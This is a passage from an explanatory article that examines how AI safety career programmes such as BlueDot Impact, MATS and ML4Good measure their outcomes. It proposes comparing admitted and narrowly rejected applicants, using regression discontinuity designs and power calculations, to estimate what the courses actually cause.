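| Rapid | $4.3 million | 1,362 | about $3,200 |
| Career transition | $5.3 million | 84 | about $63,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organisations | $1.5 million | 19 | about $79,000 |
| Media | $803,000 | 11 | about $73,000 |

About 99% of the rapid grant money has gone out since mid-April 2026, when BlueDot Impact had made 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in total. Most of these early grants were for a few hundred dollars and paid for computing time or access to AI models. A few supported people's careers more directly. One person received $5,000 to attend a biosecurity conference in Washington and meet senior people in San Francisco, and another received $8,000 to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company.

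Grants can now reach $20,000 and cover living costs, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*. Course participants and alumni are more likely than outsiders to get one.

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes much larger grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, for people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job. They send BlueDot weekly updates, talk regularly with staff about whether the plan is working, and may get introductions to people who can help. If they find a full-time role early, they return any unspent money.

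A grant like this may matter more than anything in the curriculum to a professional with rent and children to pay for, because changing careers usually means giving up one job, often before finding the next. One of the largest grants, at $200,000, would cost about as much as the course's entire 2022 intake.

The people who receive BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* are not typical graduates. Applicants have to show concrete recent action and explain what the money would change, such as whether they could start sooner or aim higher. They don't have to show that the move would be impossible without it, so many recipients were probably already well on their way. Some may never have taken a course, since BlueDot no longer requires earlier involvement. An earlier version of the grants was for course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of BlueDot's community.

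BlueDot also runs full-time programmes in person. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027, with flights, housing and food paid for. It also lists a week for people who might want to start a company together, with up to $200,000 in funding.

Someone might take AGI Strategy in the evenings, get a grant to leave work, spend two months in San Francisco and then find a job. That person would be a BlueDot success on any measure, but it would be misleading to credit the success to a 25-hour course. It is unclear whether BlueDot would count them as having an "impactful role" while they were living on the grant or only once they had the job. There were only 84 career transition grants, so counting the recipients would not raise the overall figure by much.

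The grants probably don't explain the 25% claim. BlueDot Impact was already making that claim when it counted a little over 6,000 alumni, apparently before most of the grant money went out. It now counts more than 10,000 and still gives the same percentage. Either the share has stayed the same through a year of rapid growth and new funding, or BlueDot hasn't updated the figure.

### From fintech to AI chips

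Individual careers show what happens between a course and a job, which the percentages leave out. Milos Borenovic described his in *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, a BlueDot Impact podcast interview from March 2026. He has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and around 2005 he was using small neural networks to locate devices on wireless networks. He later moved into product management, and in 2020 he joined TradeCore, a company of about 100 people that made software for brokers and financial apps. He became its chief executive.

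Borenovic grew uneasy about AI after ChatGPT came out. He found Robert Miles's YouTube videos persuasive, especially the argument that it would be very hard to correct the goals of a system smarter than its makers. He left TradeCore in 2023 and said he was partly glad to go, because the job had been difficult and the company had significant debts.

He took BlueDot's alignment and governance courses in 2024, after deciding to work on AI safety. He applied to both because he had a technical background and knew how a regulated industry works. He called the courses his "entrance door" to the field, and valued the discussions and having to produce a project that other people would see.

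Borenovic did not get a job immediately after the governance course. He saw himself as a generalist and tried to be useful on his own by starting a blog and building a website called the AI Risk Index. He was also getting to know people, and someone he believed had taken the same course introduced him to Mike McCormick of Halcyon Futures. McCormick introduced him to Lucid Computing, where he is now chief product officer and leads partnerships. The company is developing ways to check which chips a data centre contains and what AI is running on them.

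If Borenovic had been in the 2022 intake, BlueDot would have counted him among the 85 people who already wanted to enter the field. The courses gave him knowledge, and another participant provided the first of the introductions that led to a job. In hindsight, he would have spent less time on his own projects at first and more on learning which organisations existed and talking to people in them.

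### Starting a company, and starting late

Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz left their jobs as quantitative analysts at Bank of America to found Exona Labs, a start-up that helps insurers price the risks of AI. If insurers charge more to cover careless uses of AI, companies have a financial reason to be careful, much as boiler insurance once encouraged safer steam boilers. BlueDot Impact's *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?* describes how BlueDot's incubator helped Reti and Ambroz build their risk models.

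The incubator grew out of the AGI Strategy course. When BlueDot Impact launched the course in 2025, it also set up a $1 million fund and invited a few founders taking the course to work on their ideas in person. Part of the first $130,000 in grants went towards "a risk engine for AI insurance", which was probably Exona's. In a case like this, BlueDot may have taught people, advised them and helped pay for the jobs they now hold. A survey of graduates' jobs would count two founders as soon as they had a company, before anyone knew whether it would last.

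Other experienced people needed far more time than any course takes. In Chapman's *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, an urban planning consultant describes deciding at 57, after 30 years in leadership roles, to move into reducing existential risk. He had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings with around 140 people and 21 job applications. That is nearly 30 times the length of the AGI Strategy course, or almost three years at five hours a week.

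*Career lessons from twelve years of jumping around* also describes reading a great deal about AI but making real progress only after starting to talk to people in the field. The writer first had an introductory call with AI Safety Quest, which guides newcomers, then took the Center for AI Safety's course and found both the facilitator and the group very supportive.

*To the Bat Mobile!! My Mid-Career Transition into AI Safety* is by someone who had spent more than a decade in social business, education and consulting. The writer credits career advice from 80,000 Hours, encouragement from someone at Effective Altruism UK and guidance from a BlueDot facilitator. If the transition led to a job, all three organisations could reasonably report it. Adding up different programmes' reported successes would therefore count some people several times.

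These accounts are also a poor guide to how often career changes succeed. BlueDot chooses whom to interview, and people who gave up after many rejections are less likely to write about it. Even the success stories can be discouraging. One guest in BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* (2025), who now works on AI ethics and safety at Google DeepMind, had 700 job applications rejected before getting there. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs More Generalists* features the former head of a chain of pet resorts, who found it hard to get meaningful work in AI policy without a technical background. He now helps train other people for careers in the field.

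### Whether mid-career professionals do as well as students

None of BlueDot's published career figures separates mid-career professionals from students. This is a serious gap for someone with 15 years' experience who is deciding whether to apply. Professionals had to leave a job to change careers, while a student who took the 2022 course might have finished a degree by 2024 and needed a job anyway.

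Even a moderate number of students could make the 36% misleading as a figure for professionals. If half of the 342 were students, and half of those students went into AI safety, then only about 22% of the others did. If students went into AI safety at a lower rate than professionals, the 36% would be too low for professionals. Many participants in the summer 2021 round were in their mid-twenties, so the next round may have included plenty of students and recent graduates, but BlueDot doesn't say how many.

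In 2024, BlueDot decided not to advertise to students. It believed undergraduates were less likely to end up in the field, but gave no figures. Undergraduates must wait longer to take a full-time job, so a follow-up after six months or a year would understate how many of them eventually enter the field.

The definition of success can also understate what professionals achieve. The 2022 study counted people who worked roughly full-time on AI safety. A lawyer at a data protection regulator who persuades her employer to take frontier AI seriously, and spends two days a week on it, would probably not have counted. She may have more influence there than as a junior researcher elsewhere. For some experienced people, the best result of a course is to do their existing job differently, and BlueDot has not published how many graduates have done that.

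BlueDot could separate the groups in the 2022 study without contacting anyone. It asked every applicant for a CV or LinkedIn profile, and staff have already looked up what each of the 342 people went on to do.

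## Whether the courses cause the career moves

Most people who apply to a course on AI safety are already thinking about working in the field. BlueDot also favours applicants who have started to act on that interest. If a quarter of its graduates find relevant jobs, the cause could be good teaching, good selection or both, and the placement rate alone cannot show which.

Suppose 100 people take a course and 25 of them work in AI safety 18 months later. The course changed ten careers if 15 of them would have got there anyway, and none if all 25 would have. Because the placement rate is 25% in both cases, measuring the course's effect also requires the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have done without the course. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers estimate it by following similar people who did not take part.

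If a course causes ten people to move into the field, but five of them take jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, the field gains only five people. An evaluation therefore needs to find out both whether the participants would have entered the field anyway and whether their employers would have found equally good people.

BlueDot could help show what its courses change by comparing participants with the applicants it rejected, since it knows who they are and they were also interested enough to apply. BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi was therefore too pessimistic when he wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

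### Asking the participants

The easiest way to estimate a counterfactual is to ask participants what they would have done without the program. MATS, a full-time research fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, has done this more openly than most. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

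These answers are hard to interpret because "possibly" and "probably" mean quite different things and only 46% of alumni replied. A later survey drew 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and that respondents' views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist who audited AI safety talent programmes in 2026, thought this might be the report's most significant finding, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. Her worry is reasonable, but the same answer could mean that the fellowship was worth a lot to them and hard to replace. Their motivation doesn't show that they would have succeeded alone.

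Participants in a part-time course probably find it even harder to judge what would have happened without it. The urban planning consultant spent about 740 hours on his career change, so he could hardly isolate the effect of one 25-hour course.

An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, relied less on memory. The assessors looked up the careers of 101 participants from three rounds, identified those who had done more safety research after the camp than before, and judged whether each would have succeeded without it. BlueDot's staff made a similar judgement about the 20 people in the 2022 intake who had shown no earlier interest in an AI safety career. Judging individual cases is better than crediting a programme with every participant's success, but two careful people could easily disagree about the same career. The AI Safety Camp assessors also warned that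 people whose involvement seemed to increase sharply might not have needed the camp.

### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters wanted to know whether anyone had done better than this. She used AI to search for the results that 17 talent programmes had published, then checked every figure against the live page. The programmes included BlueDot, MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp. Most of the others were research or policy fellowships, which take far more time than an evening course.

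| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a round began | 0 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Whenever a programme mentioned what participants would have done without it, the information came from asking them. Several programmes also published inconsistent figures. For example, the number of fellows who got a job offer could differ between a programme's blog and its job postings. Thomas-Walters didn't think this was malicious, since large organisations tend to leave old numbers uncorrected.

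She wrote that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details, and gave BlueDot as an example. BlueDot had raised $35 million by her count, but had not explained its claim that 25% of graduates find impactful roles. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

Ryan Kidd of MATS explained the pattern differently. He believed AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. He also pointed out that MATS had the most money of the group and tried to share a lot of data. Kidd may well be right about the incentives, but they are part of the problem, because programmes have little reason to produce a comparison group if donors give millions without asking for one.

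The criticism of BlueDot's 25% claim is fair. BlueDot disclosed much more about its method in its study of the 2022 intake, but that study had no comparison group either, although the roughly 100 applicants BlueDot turned away in the same round might have served as one.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Suppose a course scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Someone who scored 71 is probably very similar to someone who scored 69, but only one of them got in. If people just above the cut-off later do much better than people just below it, getting a place on the course is the most likely reason.

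The study would work like this:

1. The course runner chooses an outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Staff take the scores from past applications and work out how far each person was above or below the line in their round.
3. Someone looks up what these people do now, using LinkedIn and other public information. Ideally, this person does not know who got in.
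4. An analyst plots the share of people working in AI safety against the application score, fits a separate line on each side of the cut-off, and measures the gap between the two lines where they meet it.

For example, the share of applicants who make a career move might rise steadily from 8% among those who scored 50 to 15% among those who scored just under 70. It might then jump to 25% at the cut-off of 70 and keep climbing. The steady rise occurs because stronger applicants do better whether or not they get in. The ten-point jump is the estimated effect of a place on the course.

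Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would make the course look better than it is, because it would mix the course's effect with advantages the admitted applicants already had. Researchers can also check whether applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are alike, for instance in how much experience they have and how many already work on AI safety. A cluster of applicants just above the cutoff would be a bad sign, because reviewers might have raised the scores of people they liked.

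Thomas-Walters thought that the ranking of applicants near a cut-off was close to random. She cited a senior researcher who had rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but many individual ratings moved by more than a point out of ten. The two researchers who turned out strongest had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". BlueDot's scores may be similarly imprecise, since the applicants it rated most highly in March 2024 were hardly more likely than other participants to produce a good project.

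One reader, who had managed technical hiring in industry, warned that reviewers often use the same score to mean different things, especially when the panel keeps changing. That is a serious problem for choosing applicants but a smaller one for this study, because inconsistent scoring makes the applicants on either side of the cutoff more alike, as long as the recorded score decided who got in.

A study's findings also depend on which jobs it counts as successes. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* listed three alumni who were working or interning on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful rather than safer). By one rough count, about 30 of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships had jobs at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A study that treated any job at Anthropic or OpenAI as a success would count such jobs in a course's favor, although some critics would consider them a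 harm.

### How many applicants it would take

A small study could easily miss a real effect. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and for a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

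where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who end up in the field. If 25% of participants and 15% of similar non-participants do, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 250 people in each group. If the second share is 20%, it gives about 1,090. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

A discontinuity design needs more people, because it has to estimate the height of each line at its very end, where there are few people to go by. If scores are evenly spread and the lines are straight, it needs about four times as many:

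| Shares being compared | Simple comparison, people in each group | Discontinuity design, people on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 15% | about 250 | about 1,000 |
| 25% and 20% | about 1,090 | about 4,400 |

Most fellowships are too small for a study that needs 1,000 participants. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, so it would need more than 30 rounds to reach that number. Thomas-Walters suggested combining data from several programmes, though the result would say little about any one of them. A small programme could instead compare the people it admitted with those who narrowly missed out. That takes fewer people, but some of the difference in outcomes would still come from how people were selected.

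BlueDot is large enough to do this study alone. It says it has trained 12,000 people, and it rejects more than half of the applicants to its most popular course, so it should also have thousands of rejected applicants. It could combine many intakes by measuring how far each person was from the admission cutoff in their own round. It wouldn't have to wait 18 months for results, because it could use past applicants. It trained 3,500 people in 2024, and its August 2024 governance course alone had more than 1,100 applications.

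BlueDot should therefore be able to detect an effect of ten percentage points. Detecting an effect of five points would be difficult even for BlueDot, since it would need nearly 9,000 applicants with scores near the cutoff.

A reader with a background in global health suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. Paying 500 of them would cost $25,000, about 40% of an average BlueDot career transition grant.

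A study that is too small could be misread as proof that the course does nothing. With 250 people on each side of the cutoff, a discontinuity design would detect a real ten-point effect only about 30% of the time. A typical result might be a gain of ten points, give or take 14, which is equally compatible with no effect and with a very large one. Publishing the whole range would help prevent this misreading, as would deciding beforehand the smallest effect that would make the course worth running.

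### What could go wrong at BlueDot

BlueDot's scores may be too coarse, since the five ratings that reviewers used in March 2024 are too few to fit reliable trend lines. But BlueDot accepted some applicants rated neutral and rejected others. Comparing these two groups would be simple and fairly convincing if the number of available facilitators mainly determined who got in, but not if staff picked the applicants who seemed most promising.

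Comparing accepted and rejected applicants can also understate a course's effect, because acceptance doesn't fully determine who takes it. BlueDot Impact runs AGI Strategy every month, so someone it rejects in May might get in by July, and some of the people it accepts never start. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants take the course and 20% of rejected ones take it later. A course that raised each participant's chance of entering the field by ten percentage points would then produce a gap of only six points between the groups. Dividing the gap by the 60-point difference in attendance corrects for this, but the study would need nearly three times as many people as it would if every accepted applicant and no rejected one took the course.

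Rejected applicants can also read the whole curriculum online or take a local version, such as the one in Montréal. The study would therefore measure what a place adds for someone who already has access to the readings, including the discussion group, the facilitator, and better access to advice and grants. For BlueDot, this is arguably more useful than a comparison with learning nothing about AI safety, since the readings cost almost nothing to share and it has to pay for the places.

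The course might also change how people describe their jobs. After a five-week course on AI governance, a civil servant may start using that phrase on LinkedIn, while a rejected applicant with the same duties writes "technology policy". Anyone searching online would count only the first as working in the field. Looking at employers and duties as well as job titles would reduce this error but not remove it.

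BlueDot would also have to consider privacy, because applicants shared their details to get a place on a course, not to have their careers tracked. Thomas-Walters wrote that a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it had a legitimate interest in using the data. It should also remove names before the analysis and report no individual results. She recommended adding a checkbox to future application forms, which BlueDot could do straight away.

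A lottery would avoid the problem with scores. The reader with a global health background proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and then follow everyone, but admitted that this would be harsh on the best candidates. Another reader thought a lottery would be fair if the programme explained it in advance, because the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise. A fairer version would admit the strongest applicants as usual and draw lots only among those near the cutoff. At BlueDot, applicants who lost the draw could apply again within a month or two, so they would give up less than someone who missed a place at MATS. But reapplications would make a long follow-up harder unless BlueDot asked those applicants to wait.

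### Objections from people who run programmes

Kidd's main objection was that MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to reach people who would never have entered otherwise. This is a strong point in a field where many people expect AGI within a few years. Someone who starts in 2027 instead of 2029 adds two years of work, perhaps when it matters most.

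A comparison group can also measure whether a course speeds up careers. Thomas-Walters replied that a study could record how long each person took to find a first role. If the share of participants who had found a role was ten points higher than in the comparison group after one year but equal after three, the course would have sped up careers without adding any. A single check at 18 months could not distinguish faster careers from additional ones, so BlueDot would need to check at least twice.

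Comparing the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected shows almost nothing about how a course affects its best participants, according to someone with experience of ML4Good's admissions. In a bootcamp of 15, this person said, the three best participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and the organisers admit the 12 partly because they can't be sure in advance who the best three will be.

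Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admissions cutoff. Neither of them had data on this. A brilliant engineer might enter the field on their own, or might take a well-paid job elsewhere because nobody invited them to a discussion group. BlueDot can use the discontinuity design to help decide whether to admit more or fewer people, but not to determine whether the course makes a difference to the strongest applicants.

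Courses may also help employers even if they don't change anyone's career. A small organisation with 500 applications can save time by looking first at people who have got through a selective programme. Thomas-Walters accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers how much they would otherwise have spent on the same search. The benefit is probably larger for fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, than for a course that may accept nearly half.

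Some readers thought evaluation would take time away from urgent work. Kidd described a "wartime mentality" in which every round counts, and said that mentors volunteer their time and won't work with fellows they didn't choose. Results could also take six to 18 months to appear. Those are good reasons not to randomise places at MATS, but Thomas-Walters pointed out that reviewing old applications wouldn't change anyone's place or mentor. BlueDot has no such mentors, and it already did much of the work for such a review when its staff looked up all 342 people from 2022.

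Another reader went further, arguing that nobody should care at this stage about measuring whether programmes work, because they do work and are at worst harmless. But this assumes what the measurement would test, and even a harmless course takes time. If 10,000 people each spend 25 hours on one, that is 250,000 hours, and some of them might have learned more by talking to someone in the field.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS that it never published, and he expected it had done the same for other large grantees. If so, Coefficient Giving, which is BlueDot's main funder, may know more than the public about the effect of BlueDot's courses. But an applicant deciding how to spend five weeks can't use a private assessment, and other researchers can't check it. One reader also argued that choosing the best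 available grants is a different task from measuring what a programme causes.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $13.1 million to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, most of them outside AI safety. In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), its staff wrote that grant applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and that Coefficient Giving might set clearer standards. The staff estimated that each dollar would produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but called the figure early and uncertain. Such an estimate depends heavily on how many of the career moves would have happened anyway. Coefficient Giving funds so many of these programmes that requiring them to follow up the people they reject would probably change practice faster than public criticism.

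### ML4Good publishes its assessment

The audit quickly led ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps with all costs paid, to publish an impact assessment it had written for a funding application.

In its assessment, ML4Good gives the response rate for its alumni survey and tries to estimate the results for people who didn't reply. This matters because unsuccessful alumni may be less willing to answer. If 60 of 100 alumni reply and 30 of those have relevant jobs, the rate is 50% among respondents but could be as low as 30% among all alumni. ML4Good also published the full cost of each outcome, with caveats. It chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, so it couldn't pick whichever gave the best result.

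ML4Good still had no comparison group, but said it would try to include one for its next intake. Its admissions process would suit this well, because each bootcamp gets 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and admits about 20, leaving about 20 who narrowly missed out after an interview. At 12 bootcamps a year, that makes around 240 people in each group, almost enough for a simple comparison to distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 15%. The interviewers presumably had reasons for their choices, so part of any difference between the groups would still come from selection.

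ML4Good also asks participants to agree, before they attend, to take follow-up surveys. BlueDot could easily do the same, and could ask every applicant, accepted or not, to agree to one short survey.

### Whether the job would have gone to someone as good

Tracking rejected applicants can't show whether participants' jobs would have been filled just as well without the course. If BlueDot helps a participant get a research post over an equally good candidate, that would count as a success even with a perfect comparison group. According to Thomas-Walters, none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this.

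Another junior research applicant with a 25-hour course behind them probably adds little, because fellowships may already be training more junior researchers than the field can employ. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, roughly as many as BlueDot's chief executive estimates already work full-time in the whole field. Even if some people complete two fellowships and others go back to a degree or an old job, the field would have to grow extremely fast to employ most of them.

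BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026) reports that the organisations mainly struggled to find people who care about AI risk and can lead work without much supervision. They were willing to hire people from outside the field who had done excellent work on similar projects, such as an engineer who had shipped reliable software at a fast-growing company or a policy lead who had worked directly with government. Most had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they looked for people with other reasons to join.

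This also helps explain the shortage of senior researchers. Few experienced people are available to supervise all the new fellows, so organisations hire only juniors who need very little help. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research recommended more practical preparation, including placing people directly in policy work and letting them work on production code, neither of which a part-time discussion course offers.

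Operations jobs have a similar problem. An opening may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. For senior posts, employers often have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little commitment to the field. If a senior post stays empty, the organisation may be unable to hire the researchers who would depend on it.

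A course for working professionals could make the most difference when it brings in someone with skills that AI safety organisations struggle to find. For example, a head of operations at a hospital may have run large teams for 15 years but know almost nothing about AI safety. Five weeks of reading and discussion might teach her enough to understand what an AI safety organisation does and decide whether she wants to work there, though they wouldn't make her a researcher. If she then joined an organisation that had found no other suitable candidate after months of looking, the field would gain someone it would otherwise have lacked.

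BlueDot makes much the same argument in its article on the interviews. It says that a lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable people, and that employers see its AGI Strategy course as a strong sign of motivation. But BlueDot ends the article by inviting readers to apply to the course, and doesn't say how many employers held this view or whether any had hired someone because of it.

An independent survey provides some support for a causal effect. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on AGI about their hiring needs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone enough knowledge of AI to be hired for jobs other than technical research, provided the person was talented or already had one to three years of relevant experience. *Survey results*, another version of the article,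 lists BlueDot's courses first among its recommended steps, ahead of MATS and the GovAI fellowships.

This is better evidence than BlueDot's own article, although 80,000 Hours has long sent people to BlueDot's courses. But it only shows what employers say they want. When more than 10,000 people have taken a course, its certificate may also no longer make an applicant stand out as motivated. And if the certificate only helps an employer choose between two equally good applicants, it just changes which of them gets the job.

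Employers' assumptions can also keep experienced people out, whatever they have studied. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government. Several people had told the commenter that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although public health staff regularly make decisions with little information. A course might help someone like this meet people who would judge them more fairly, but it can't do much about a hiring manager who has already ruled them out.

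BlueDot could find out more by asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggested briefly asking them, when they hire someone, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if that candidate hadn't applied. The hire counts as a real gain if the employer says it would have advertised again, but as a replacement if it says it would have hired the next person, who was just as good. 80,000 Hours has collected similar evidence, recording 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

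The counterfactual is different for people who start organisations, because they don't take a job from another candidate. The two founders of Exona Labs created their own posts, and the company will create more if it grows. But founders do compete for money, so for a start-up that depends on grants, the counterfactual is whatever else the donor would have funded.
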